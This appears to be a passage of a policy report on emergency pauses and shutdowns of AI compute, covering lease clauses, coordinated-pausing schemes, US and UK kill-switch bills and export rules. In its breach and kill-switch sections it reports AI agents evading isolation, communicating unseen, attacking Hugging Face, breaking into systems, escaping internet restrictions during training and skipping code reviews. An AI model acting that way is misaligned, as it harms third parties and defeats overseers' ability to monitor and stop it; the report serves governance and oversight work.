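| Notice can start only after the 180 days | 270 days | $11.25 billion |
| Neither side cancels | May 2029 | Nearly $45 billion |

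The two accounts are mostly compatible, because the filing gives the payments due if nobody cancels, and Musk was describing how soon someone could cancel. They differ mainly on the 180-day minimum, which the filing reportedly leaves out. This difference hardly matters in an emergency, because Anthropic has three months even on the shortest reading. Only the claimed right to reclaim the machines for harm to humanity might work quickly enough, and any terms beyond Musk's post don't appear to be public.

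### A competitor as judge of an emergency

Using that right would mostly affect Anthropic's customers. According to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*, Anthropic planned to use the SpaceX capacity mainly for inference for Claude subscribers, and it raised customers' usage limits as soon as it had the deal. If the danger came from a new model in training at Amazon, SpaceX could take back all of Colossus 1 without interrupting that training.

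Musk has also cited both harm to humanity and a shortage of compute as reasons for wanting the machines back. Outsiders would struggle to tell which was the real reason, because either way SpaceX would regain chips it could use for Grok and a competitor would lose them.

The rent gives SpaceX the opposite incentive. It is $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, while xAI lost $6.4 billion from operations in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion. A provider that depends this heavily on one tenant might ignore a real emergency.

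So far the rent seems to have mattered more. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real computer systems during tests, which a hostile SpaceX could have called harmful. The lease evidently survived, because Anthropic's October prospectus still lists its agreements with SpaceX. This is weak evidence of how SpaceX would behave if it badly needed the chips. Gene Munster, an investor whom Roytburg interviewed, gave the deal an 80% chance of still existing in two years. He thought Musk, who "can change his mind", was a bigger risk than the provision.

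A provider can probably be trusted to judge whether machines it rents to a rival are being used to attack a hospital, because network records would show the attack and somebody else could check them afterwards. It should not judge whether a rival's AI harms humanity, because that standard is vague enough to cover almost any complaint about a chatbot. A safer clause would list specific events, limit how long the provider could act alone, and require an outside review.

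### Four versions of coordinated pausing

*Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper by Alaga and Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes how developers might pause together. Under this scheme, the most advanced models are first tested for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software flaws or helping to develop biological weapons. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing that model and similar ones, restricts access to similar models already on sale, and holds back related research. Other developers, once told, do the same with their own similar models.

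The developers then investigate, add safeguards, and resume once they meet a safety threshold. Alaga and Schuett suggest that this threshold might be stricter than the one that triggered the pause. They don't define either threshold or how similar two models must be, and these are the most contentious questions a real scheme would have to settle.

Their pause applies to models but leaves the machines available for other work. They advise developers to plan projects that would use this capacity, which would avoid most of the cost of idle chips. Using the machines this way would also make compliance harder to check by metering power, because a data centre would be just as busy during the pause as before it.

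The scheme has four versions. A failed test is the trigger in all four, but different people run the tests and enforce the result. The last column shows a defector's gain, inferred from the penalties in each version.

| Version | Who runs the tests | Who decides when to resume | Who enforces the pause | What a defector gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Developers, outsiders or both | Each developer | Nobody, apart from public pressure | A lead over rivals, at the cost of bad publicity |
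| Collective agreement | An outside auditor | Developers together | Other developers, through contractual penalties | The same lead, minus the penalty |
| Shared auditor | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor, under its contracts | A lead until the auditor notices, minus any damages |
| Legal requirement | An outside auditor | A regulator | The regulator, with fines | A lead only if enforcement is slow or fines are small |

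In the voluntary version, developers publish their test results before releasing a model, and outside researchers can then raise concerns. Each developer decides whether to pause and for how long. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 come closest to this, though each company was mainly dealing with its own incidents. Alaga and Schuett prefer any of the other versions, because even one developer that doesn't pause might cause severe harm.

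In a collective agreement, the developers sign a contract with penalties, and an independent arbitrator settles disputes. Alternatively, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, could make pausing a condition of membership. Alaga and Schuett doubt that developers would sign a binding contract. They also point out that courts often can't force a company to keep this sort of promise, so a developer could pay the penalty and continue.

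The penalty would have to be large. Anthropic would have lost around $1 billion in sales during two weeks without inference, so paying a fixed penalty of $500 million would have been cheaper than pausing. Alaga and Schuett suggest tying penalties to revenue. A penalty of 5% of annual revenue, a figure chosen only for illustration, would have been about $1.6 billion at Anthropic's rate in early 2026. Defecting would then have cost Anthropic more than pausing, unless its lead over competitors was worth more than the difference.

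They consider the shared auditor particularly promising. Every developer signs with the same auditor, which tests all their models, tells the other developers when a model fails, and decides when work can resume. In 2023 they thought only ARC Evals, since renamed METR, could do the job. Its access to the models would let the auditor detect some cheating, though a developer might still hide a model from it. Developers might also be reluctant to give one organisation so much power over their business.

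If each developer chose its own auditor instead, the auditors would struggle to agree on what counted as dangerous. Alaga and Schuett warn that a developer that had fallen behind might want to trigger a pause to catch up, and a leading developer might trigger one dishonestly to slow its competitors. They propose open testing and protection for whistleblowers because they think faking a dangerous result would probably involve several teams, and someone on them might report it.

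The legal version is the only one in which a public body decides when work resumes. It should produce the highest compliance, but passing a law takes time, companies may lobby to weaken it, and a government that favours the industry might not enforce it. Alaga and Schuett want pausing to become a legal requirement eventually.

Compute providers have only a small role in the proposal. Alaga and Schuett suggest that cloud companies could write pauses into their terms of service and restrict a developer's access to computing during a pause. Providers could also compare digital fingerprints to check that the model a developer runs is the one the auditor tested. Such a contract could require each provider to suspend the named model as soon as the auditor sent notice, so the provider would not have to judge the danger itself.

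Such clauses would constrain developers that rent compute much more than those that own it. Anthropic rents from several companies, each of which could enforce a pause against it. Google trains Gemini on its own chips, and xAI runs on its parent company's, so neither has an independent provider that could cut it off. A scheme that relied on rental contracts would therefore favour Google and xAI. Both would have to make a separate promise directly to the auditor.

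### What companies and employees accepted in 2026

Public support for slowing down grew quickly in the summer of 2026. In late July, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026) and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

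The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the signatories did not ask anyone to stop or pause. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, strongly endorsed the request and described it as preparation for future coordination. The employees signed as individuals, so the statement doesn't bind their employers.

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower improvement in AI capabilities but said that this did not mean halting training. He proposed three steps:

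- Each leading company gives outside evaluators continuous access to its work, much like an employee's.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Amodei compared the evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. The evaluators would check that a company kept its safety promises, report incidents and assess how it trains its models. He didn't list stopping a training run among their tasks. He acknowledged that some forms of coordination in the second step are legally challenging and would need government support.

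Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would accept evaluators too. Musk endorsed the essay but thought research was unlikely to slow, and suggested companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

On 29 September, US President Donald Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Each company promised internal controls on its models, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the work. The controls should ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to the text quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*.

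The accord is not legally enforceable. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves". Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord also sets up no common auditor and no single way of testing. If the companies tried to pause together under it, they would have the problem Alaga and Schuett foresaw, in which different auditors disagree about what is dangerous.

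None of these documents is known to commit a compute provider to halt a tenant's work. The accord makes each company responsible for its own technology, so Google has to watch over Gemini but has no duty to stop Claude running on its chips. Microsoft and Amazon, two of the largest compute providers, are outside even this voluntary arrangement. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

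*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, outlines a possible US law covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators and has taken what Amodei calls first steps towards following the rest voluntarily. But Anthropic rents most of its compute, and its promises can't bind the companies that own the machines. Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". That needn't rule out a short emergency halt to one workload, but it suggests that even the company most publicly in favour of slowing down would resist a broad pause.

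### Provider, vote or independent administrator

A scheme covering several providers would need to settle who can order a pause. The main options are to let each provider decide, have the member companies vote, or appoint an independent administrator.

| Who decides | Speed | Likely bias | Resistance to defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each provider | Minutes, if its staff see the danger | Rivalry favours stopping; rent favours waiting | Weak, because the tenant can move to another provider |
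| A vote of members | Probably hours | Members may punish a rival or protect their own models | Moderate, if the contract has large penalties |
| An independent administrator | Perhaps under an hour, with staff on duty | Less commercial bias, but it may depend on members' fees | Strongest, if providers have agreed beforehand to obey |

A provider acting alone is fastest because it controls the machines, but its decision doesn't bind anyone else. Suppose Provider A suspends a developer using 100,000 GPUs, and Provider B has enough spare capacity for the work. At the price assumed earlier, B would earn $6 million a day by taking the customer. Developers have a similar problem. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) describes a consensus among them that a slowdown may be needed but that no lab can risk slowing down alone.

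A vote would bind more companies, but they would have to be reachable at night. Waiting for all five members of a scheme would be as unreliable as waiting for all five providers in the earlier example. But if each member has the same 90% chance of responding within an hour, the chance that at least three do is 99%. A voting scheme should therefore let a majority decide. Members would still need time to review the evidence, some of which the affected developer might want to keep secret from its competitors.

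Firms voting on a pause would be biased towards approving an order that stopped only a rival, because they would gain from it. If the order also covered similar models, as Alaga and Schuett propose, they would have to stop their own work and might vote against a badly needed pause. A vote among competitors is also the option most likely to raise objections under competition law.

An independent administrator would avoid much of this, as long as no single company could dismiss or defund it. But it might be too cautious, because the public would blame it more readily for a missed disaster than for an unnecessary pause. The embedded evaluators could give it evidence, since they already work inside the developers. They probably shouldn't also order pauses, because companies would then have more reason to hide things from them.

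The most workable arrangement would probably let a provider that sees an attack coming from its machines isolate or suspend the workload immediately, for up to 24 hours. The administrator would then confirm, narrow or cancel the order, and a confirmed order would apply at every provider in the scheme. If the administrator did nothing, the suspension would lapse, so a provider acting in bad faith could hold up a rival for a day at most. Members would vote only on the rules and on who runs the scheme, well before any emergency.

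Companies could still leave the agreement when they saw a pause coming, so it would need a notice period much longer than a likely pause. The 90 days in SpaceX's lease would be about right, though that is far too long to wait when stopping a dangerous system.

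## Government powers to requisition or shut down compute

Governments can order companies to do things they never agreed to in a contract, but few existing powers fit AI compute well. The US tool for obtaining capacity is the priority-rated order, which a supplier must fill before its other contracts. Nobody appears to have tried one on rented AI chips, and the EU's nearest equivalent probably doesn't cover them. Powers to stop AI workloads are mostly still proposals. The main proposals are the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US Congress, and two amendments to a British cybersecurity bill.

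### Priority-rated orders in the United States

Title I of the Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 as the US rearmed for the Korean War, lets the president require companies to put contracts needed for national defense ahead of all their other work. Congress has since widened "national defense" to include emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. A pandemic or a large cyberattack on hospitals could therefore qualify.

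The Commerce Department runs the priority-rating system for most industries. An authorised agency places an ordinary order and adds a rating, either DO or the higher DX. The supplier must fill DX orders before DO orders, and both before unrated ones, even if this delays customers who ordered first. The supplier normally has 10 or 15 working days to accept or reject the order. After a disaster, the agency can demand an answer in as little as six hours.

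An agency that places a rated order still has to pay for the compute. If it needed 30,000 GPUs for two weeks, it would be buying about 10 million GPU-hours, which would cost $25 million at the $2.50 per GPU-hour assumed earlier. A later section covers the losses of the displaced tenants.

Title I applies to services and facilities as well as goods, so renting out GPUs probably falls within it. A supplier can refuse a rated order on a few grounds, including that the order is for something it provides only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years. AWS couldn't use this exception because it rents GPUs to anyone, but a developer that built a cluster purely for its own models might be able to. SpaceX would have had a better claim to it before leasing Colossus 1 to Anthropic.

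The Title I rules were written with factories in mind. A manufacturer told to prioritise an order changes next month's deliveries, but a cloud company with no idle chips would have to preempt running jobs. An agency using Title I to get compute in an emergency should therefore specify the chip type, start time and end date, and preferably find out beforehand which tenants would have to move.

The criminal penalty for wilfully disobeying is a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. The fine is tiny compared with the $1.25 billion a month that SpaceX charges Anthropic, so only the prison term would be much of a deterrent. Large companies usually comply anyway, partly because the government is an important customer.

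Title I is also temporary. Congress renewed it in 2018 until 30 September 2025, and it lapses without further extensions. An agency planning to rely on it in late 2026 would first have to check that it was still in force. The Act's provisions on voluntary agreements between companies, which the next section covers, are permanent.

In a 2023 executive order, President Joe Biden used the Defense Production Act's information-gathering powers to make companies report very large training runs and computing clusters. The reports might have grown into a partial registry, but Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

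### Europe's emergency law

The EU's Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act, which has applied since 29 May 2026, is meant to keep goods, services and workers moving between member states in a crisis. National governments, acting together in the Council of the EU, must first declare an emergency. If there are serious shortages, the European Commission can then ask companies to prioritise particular supplies. A company can decline, but if it accepts, it must put the request ahead of its other contracts.

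These requests cover crisis-relevant goods, but using someone else's computer is normally a service. Requesting the chips themselves wouldn't work either, because the Act excludes semiconductors, which have their own emergency rules under the European Chips Act of 2023. Those rules can require certain chip factories to prioritise crisis orders, which helps a government that needs more chips next year but doesn't free any chips already in use in a data centre.

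The Commission can also buy supplies, possibly including cloud computing, on behalf of several member states. As a buyer, it would have no right to displace other customers. A European government that needed a company's GPUs the same day would have to rely on its own national emergency law or on a reservation it had already paid for.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representative Ted Lieu's bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), would let the secretary of homeland security order an AI company to shut down a model. The details below come from a draft dated 13 July 2026, and the version introduced in the House may differ. The secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American networks.

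The bill covers a company that meets three conditions:

- It operates a covered AI system, or a larger system that includes one.
- It makes that system available to others, for example through a hosted service.
- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

A covered AI system is one whose development took more than $100 million of computing at market prices. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, that is 40 million GPU-hours, or about 17 days on 100,000 GPUs. The thresholds could change quickly, because CISA would have to update the definitions of a covered company and a covered system within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that.

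The bill would require covered companies to be able to stop inference, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. When writing the detailed rules, CISA would have to consider requiring gentler steps: slowing inference, reducing the system's compute, disabling one capability, or moving customers to an earlier version. These gentler steps roughly match the technical measures for pausing workloads described earlier, but the final rules might leave some out because the bill only requires CISA to consider them. CISA would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

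The bill's list of required capabilities doesn't include stopping training. The omission may not matter much for reinforcement learning, which relies on inference, and an order to shut down the system would presumably cover its training too. Naming training in the bill would still be simpler.

The secretary could issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

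- Something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
- The system conceals its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The developer or operator loses control, meaning that the system pursues a goal neither of them intended.

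The threshold for death and damage is high, but the threshold for loss of control may be very low. In *Cyber security*, an opinion piece about AI in British companies, Miller reports that his firm's AI agents changed colleagues' code and skipped required reviews. If such an agent ran on a covered model, its behaviour might count as loss of control, although nobody would want the government to shut down the model over it. The main safeguard is that any order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

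The secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, but wouldn't need their agreement. The company would then have to carry out the order, save the model's weights and activity records, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had finished. CISA would check this through an audit, remote data or an inspection. The secretary would also have to report to Congress, though the draft sets no deadline.

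A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order, and would have to comply in the meantime. The secretary would then have five days to decide, and if no decision came, the request would be denied. A company that used all of its 48 hours could wait a week for an answer. If the order stopped all of Anthropic's inference, the company would lose about $500 million in usage-based sales over that week, at its rate in the first half of 2026. A company could also appeal to the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, within 60 days of the order.

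The draft doesn't limit how long an order lasts or set conditions for restarting. This is a serious gap, because long pauses do far more damage than lost checkpoints. An automatic expiry after, say, seven days would force the secretary to justify each extension.

A company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day, and other violations could bring fines of up to $2 million a day. Anthropic earned roughly $72 million a day from usage, so on those figures it would lose more by stopping inference than by paying the maximum fine. The secretary could also ask the attorney general to take the company to court, and openly defying a judge would be much more dangerous for a company than paying a fine.

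The U.S. Congress lists the bill as H.R. 9917, introduced on 23 July 2026. TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* described it as in the very early stages. It doesn't appear to have come to a vote, and it currently gives no one any power.

### Does the bill cover a company that only hosts the model?

The bill probably doesn't cover a provider that only rents out machines, because such a provider doesn't operate the model in the usual sense and its income comes from renting out chips. A cloud company that runs the model and sells access to it is more likely to be covered. The bill doesn't define "operates", so the answers in this table are estimates.

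| Arrangement | Runs the model? | Offers it to others? | Probably covered for that model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A landlord supplies a building and electricity | No | No | No |
| SpaceX leases Colossus 1 to Anthropic | Probably not | No | No |
| A cloud company sells a rival's model on its own service | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it earns enough from it |
| A marketplace passes requests to the developer's machines | No | Yes | Doubtful |
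| The developer serves its own model from rented machines | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it earns enough from it |

A large cloud company may well be covered because of its own models. But an order concerning Claude would go to Anthropic, and Google's responsibility for Gemini wouldn't automatically make Google a fallback for shutting down Claude.

This is reasonable as long as the developer is willing and able to obey. If the developer has lost control of its software or refuses to act, the draft gives the secretary no clear power to send the order to the five or more providers running the model. Congress could fix this by letting the secretary direct a provider to suspend a named workload if the developer hasn't done so within an hour. The provider would have to find and stop the model, but wouldn't have to decide whether it was dangerous.

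### Testing the bill on the Hugging Face breach

The July 2026 breach is a good test because the attacker and the damage were real. According to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, around 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated began communicating with each other through a message board. They exchanged about 70,000 messages and files over several days without anyone noticing, and 700 of them carried out the attack.

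The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th. The bill's draft is dated 13 July, so the breach probably strengthened support for the bill but can't have been the reason for writing it. The first of the two British amendments is older than the bill's draft.

OpenAI would easily count as a covered company, since it sells access to its models and earns far more than $500 million. Whether the breach was a covered incident is much less clear.

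| Trigger | Did the breach meet it? |
|---|---|
| Interfering with a shutdown instruction | Apparently not |
| At least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | Probably not, since no losses on that scale are known |
| Hiding from a monitoring mechanism | Arguably, though going unnoticed isn't the same as hiding |
| Loss of control | Very likely, unless the exclusion for testing applies |

All four triggers apply only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and the bill's definition requires a controlled environment. OpenAI's agents were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation, so its lawyers could argue that the whole episode was structured testing, a term the bill doesn't define. The government could reply that the test ended when the agents broke into a company that had never agreed to take part.

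The government has the better argument, but nobody should have to argue over the legal meaning of "outside" during an attack. The bill could state that the exclusion ends once a system affects anyone who hasn't consented to the test. The exclusion would still protect tests that provoke bad behaviour in a sealed environment, which is presumably its purpose.

A second difficulty is that OpenAI had not released the research model mainly responsible for the breach, and the draft bill supports two readings of how it treats unreleased models. On the narrow reading, the bill covers a company only for systems it offers to others, which would exclude this model. On the broader reading, OpenAI is covered because it sells other models, and the secretary can then issue orders about any expensive system it runs. Neither reading would cover a developer that kept all its models to itself.

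Even if the bill had been in force and clearly applied, it wouldn't have stopped the breach. OpenAI didn't work out until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, a week after the attack had ended. The bill would give companies 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, so OpenAI's report might not have arrived until 4 August. An order could have prevented a second attack, but by then OpenAI was restricting the work on its own initiative.

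Anthropic's break-ins also happened during evaluations, so they raise the same question about testing. OpenAI's incident of 20 September, in which an agent got around internet restrictions during training, is a better fit because a training run is hard to describe as structured testing. But OpenAI had not released that model either.

### Two British amendments

The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill updates security rules for essential services. It also extends them to data centres, minister Kanishka Narayan told MPs (*Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate*, Parallel Parliament, 2026). Two parliamentarians have tried to add a power to shut those data centres down.

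Labour MP Alex Sobel published his version first. *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (Sobel, 2026) would let ministers make regulations giving the government this power. Eleven other MPs from several parties supported him. ControlAI, which campaigns for tighter rules on advanced AI, worked on the clause with him and describes that work in *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*.

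Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a similar clause in the House of Lords in August. It appears in the UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026).

| | Sobel | Clement-Jones |
|---|---|---|
| What ministers could shut down | Data centres, or AI systems they make available to many people or to essential services | Data centres, or AI systems that anyone makes available on that scale |
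| Who would have to prepare | Data centre operators | Data centre operators and AI companies |
| Required preparation | Shutdown equipment, a secure channel to the government, and regular drills | The same |
| Penalty for failing to prepare | An offence, with no sentence specified | Up to two years in prison, a fine, or both |
| Before restarting | An incident report and measures to prevent a repeat | The same |
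| Report to Parliament | Within seven days | Within seven days |

Both clauses have the same three-part trigger. A minister must have reasonable grounds to believe that an important network or computer system has been compromised, that an AI system caused or contributed to this, and that the result could be catastrophic. Catastrophic means large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

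This threshold is much higher than loss of control in the American bill, but it has no exclusion for testing, so an evaluation that went wrong could meet it. The Hugging Face breach probably wouldn't have, because the attack wasn't known to threaten British essential services or many lives.

The preparation is probably the most useful part of either clause, and the drills would be valuable even if no minister ever used the power. In September, OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop one of its own training runs by hand. A data centre that had practised receiving and carrying out an order would be less likely to lose time working out who was allowed to do what.

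Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* describes the Sobel clause as giving operators as much notice as possible, but the clause requires written notice only after the government has acted, and then "as soon as reasonably practicable". The operator could then go to the High Court, which could confirm, change or cancel the requirements, or order compensation.

In Sobel's text, the notice requirement and the right to go to court apply to the government's powers to close premises or turn systems off itself when it suspects an operator of breaking the preparation rules. They don't expressly apply to the original shutdown order, though a company could presumably still challenge that order in court in the ordinary way. Clement-Jones's version adds a paragraph on sentencing but keeps some of the old cross-references, so its notice rule points to the wrong paragraph.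 These mistakes would be easy to correct, but they show that neither clause is ready to use.

Both clauses also focus on shutdown. A minister would often do better to order the operator to isolate one workload, and the regulations would need to permit such an order.

### What the British government did instead

Ministers have not accepted either clause. Computer Weekly reported that the government had not endorsed Sobel's. MPs debated a group of new clauses on 16 June, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Sobel's clause presumably did not pass, since Clement-Jones proposed nearly the same text in August.

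The government's position shifted over the autumn. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported on 4 September that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious national security risks. On 12 October, Narayan told Parliament that the government would create a specialist team for major incidents involving AI agents and consider changes to the bill (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026).

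Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, thought the plans did too little. She pointed out in the ITPro article *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that they contained no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on AI developers.

The government proposed an AI amendment a week later, on 19 October. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, it is meant to help officials learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent a repeat, with detailed rules and a consultation to follow. Miller says the resulting clause lets the government gather information when someone loses "oversight or control" of an AI agent. When an MP asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover, he said he might have to write to her.

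The Lords added AI agents to the bill, and by late November MPs were debating it again. Neither shutdown clause appears to have survived.

The government may still get a limited power to stop AI by another route. The bill would already let the government direct particular companies for national security purposes. In the UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026), the government proposed a further power over what those companies buy. A minister could order an essential service to restrict, modify or disable a supplier's product that created a national security risk. The minister would normally have to consult the service and the supplier first, but could skip this for security reasons and could order both to keep the direction secret.

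A minister could probably use this to make an electricity company stop using a dangerous AI model. It's less suited to a data centre whose tenant owns the dangerous model, because the tenant is buying a service from the data centre, not supplying one. The general power of direction might cover that case, since the bill makes data centres regulated companies. But without the equipment and drills set out in the shutdown clauses, the operator might not be able to obey quickly.

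### A duty that failed and an export rule that worked

Two years earlier, California came close to giving compute providers control over shutdowns. Senate Bill 1047, passed by the legislature in August 2024, applied to clusters capable of at least 10²⁰ calculations a second, or about 100,000 chips each performing a quadrillion calculations a second. If a customer rented enough capacity to train one of the largest models, the operator would have had to identify the customer, ask whether it planned to do so, and keep records.

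SB 1047 would also have required the operator to be able to promptly shut down everything the customer was using to train or run models, a duty that H.R. 9917 doesn't place on providers. But SB 1047 didn't give a state official a general power to order a shutdown. It is now only a possible template, because Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He argued that it singled out large, expensive models without considering how risky their uses were.

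Export law has had more practical effect. In 2026 the US government used it to suspend Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's models. American export rules can require a company to get a licence before it sends controlled technology abroad or shares it with foreign nationals inside the US. The Commerce Department can impose this requirement on a single company by letter, with immediate effect, which is much faster than issuing a new regulation.

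If a company runs an online service with customers and staff from many countries and can't reliably tell who is foreign, the easiest way to comply with a licence requirement may be to withdraw the model from everyone. The requirement is open to legal argument, because the department has traditionally treated using software on an American server differently from sending it abroad.

Export rules control who receives a technology and have no built-in way to stop the machines. A developer could obey them and keep training the model with authorized staff. This makes them a poor tool for halting a system that is attacking other companies. They might help keep a dangerous model away from foreign customers, but officials would still have to justify using a trade law for a safety emergency.

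### Abuse, weakness and false comfort

Any power to switch off a company's main product could be misused. Under H.R. 9917, the same political appointee would decide that an incident had occurred, issue the order and hear the first appeal. The bill defines loss of control so broadly that an administration hostile to a company could probably find something in its models' behaviour that fits. The bill also exempts from freedom of information laws the non-public information that companies submit. This protects trade secrets and security details, but it would make it harder for outsiders to examine a doubtful order.

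Supporters can point to the requirement for proportionate action, the report to Congress and the appeals court. In Britain, Clement-Jones described his version as a "vital safety net" to be used only as a last resort, and Parliament would debate each use soon afterwards. These safeguards offer real protection against prolonged abuse of the power but less against brief abuse, because a company could lose a week of sales or miss an important launch before a judge reviewed the case.

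Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, raises a related objection to the UK government's own AI amendment, arguing that it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world, with little time for Parliament to examine it. She also worries that developers will keep their best models out of Britain, and cites research that they had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases there compared with the US. That figure concerns regulation in general, so it does not show how companies would react to a shutdown power they expected nobody to use. However, Britain has no general-purpose AI developer of its own to fall back on if foreign companies withhold their models.

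Other critics think a kill switch would do too little. Mark Boost runs Civo, a British cloud company that competes with American providers. In ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, he welcomed the Lords proposal but argued that dependence on foreign technology companies already gives other countries a kill switch over Britain. Civo would benefit if customers agreed, but he is right that a British minister can't order an American company to keep a service running.

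The supporters draw the opposite conclusion from the same dependence. ControlAI founder Andrea Miotti wrote on X, in a post quoted by Computer Weekly, that the UK isn't truly sovereign over AI if it can't "pull the plug" on a threat within its borders. Both men have a point, and neither measure replaces the other. A shutdown power helps when attackers are using machines in Britain, and domestic capacity helps when somebody abroad cuts Britain off.

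False assurance seems the most serious risk in light of the events of 2026. A minister with the power to shut down compute might assume that the danger was under control. But OpenAI's agents went unnoticed for days, and that power would not have helped until someone noticed them. Miller makes this point about his own company's agents, whose misbehaviour was hidden 50 to 100 steps into their tasks. He wants companies to record what their agents do and to treat near misses as warnings.

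Supporters could fairly answer that nobody proposes a switch as a substitute for monitoring. H.R. 9917 requires incident reports, and the British clauses require drills and regular government reports on possible causes. Some people in the industry also want a switch, including Richard Wainwright of the security company Okta, who called for Parliament to consider one in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. A narrow power with a short expiry date is probably worth having, but governments should spend more effort on detecting incidents than on the switch.

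### Where a national order stops

The American bill and the British clauses would reach abroad in different ways. H.R. 9917 targets the company that operates the model. If the secretary ordered Anthropic to stop inference on a model, Anthropic would presumably have to stop it in Europe and Asia as well as in the US. British hospitals using the model would lose it at the same time, and the British government would have no say.

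The British clauses apply mainly to buildings. They could stop the work of any tenant in a British data centre, British or foreign, but they couldn't switch off machines in another country. Google, for example, provides computing for ChatGPT in both the UK and the Netherlands. If a minister closed the British site, OpenAI's software might send the same requests to the Dutch one within seconds. Clement-Jones's version would also cover companies that offer AI to many people in Britain, possibly including foreign ones. But a British court would find it hard to enforce an order against a company with no staff or property in Britain.

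Neither approach would do much about a Chinese company running its own model in China. Both would also be hard to apply to a model whose weights anyone can download, since there may be thousands of copies and no operator who controls them all. Similarly, the US can issue a priority-rated order to an American provider, but it can't use one to make a foreign company hand over chips in its own country.

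Governments can also block each other's access to AI models without declaring an emergency. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the US from access to frontier models. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, has since resumed testing. If a model had gone wrong during the block, one of the few public bodies able to examine it might have had no recent experience with it.

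The cascading crises that Wilkinson and colleagues describe in their Chatham House paper would rarely stay in one country. A cyberattack could start on machines in Virginia, hit a bank in London and set off a market panic in Tokyo. At a minimum, governments would need to know whom to call in other governments, what evidence they would accept from each other, and how much warning they would give before shutting down a service that others depend on. They could agree on this without giving anyone power over another country's data centres.

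In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a far more drastic proposal, a draft treaty called *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, a coalition led by the US and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations. A run on 100,000 chips, each doing a quadrillion calculations a second, would reach that limit in less than three hours. Countries would have to move clusters more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into registered facilities, where inspectors could monitor them.

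The draft is designed for a long halt to AI development, and no government has adopted it. But its inspectors would know where most of the world's AI chips were and already have access to the buildings, which would make an emergency pause across borders much easier to carry out and check. The draft would also require the US and China to open their most valuable data centres to each other's scrutiny, which goes far beyond anything either has accepted. For the foreseeable future, a government that needs to stop a workload abroad will probably need the agreement of the other government or the company.

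## Keeping the arrangement within competition law

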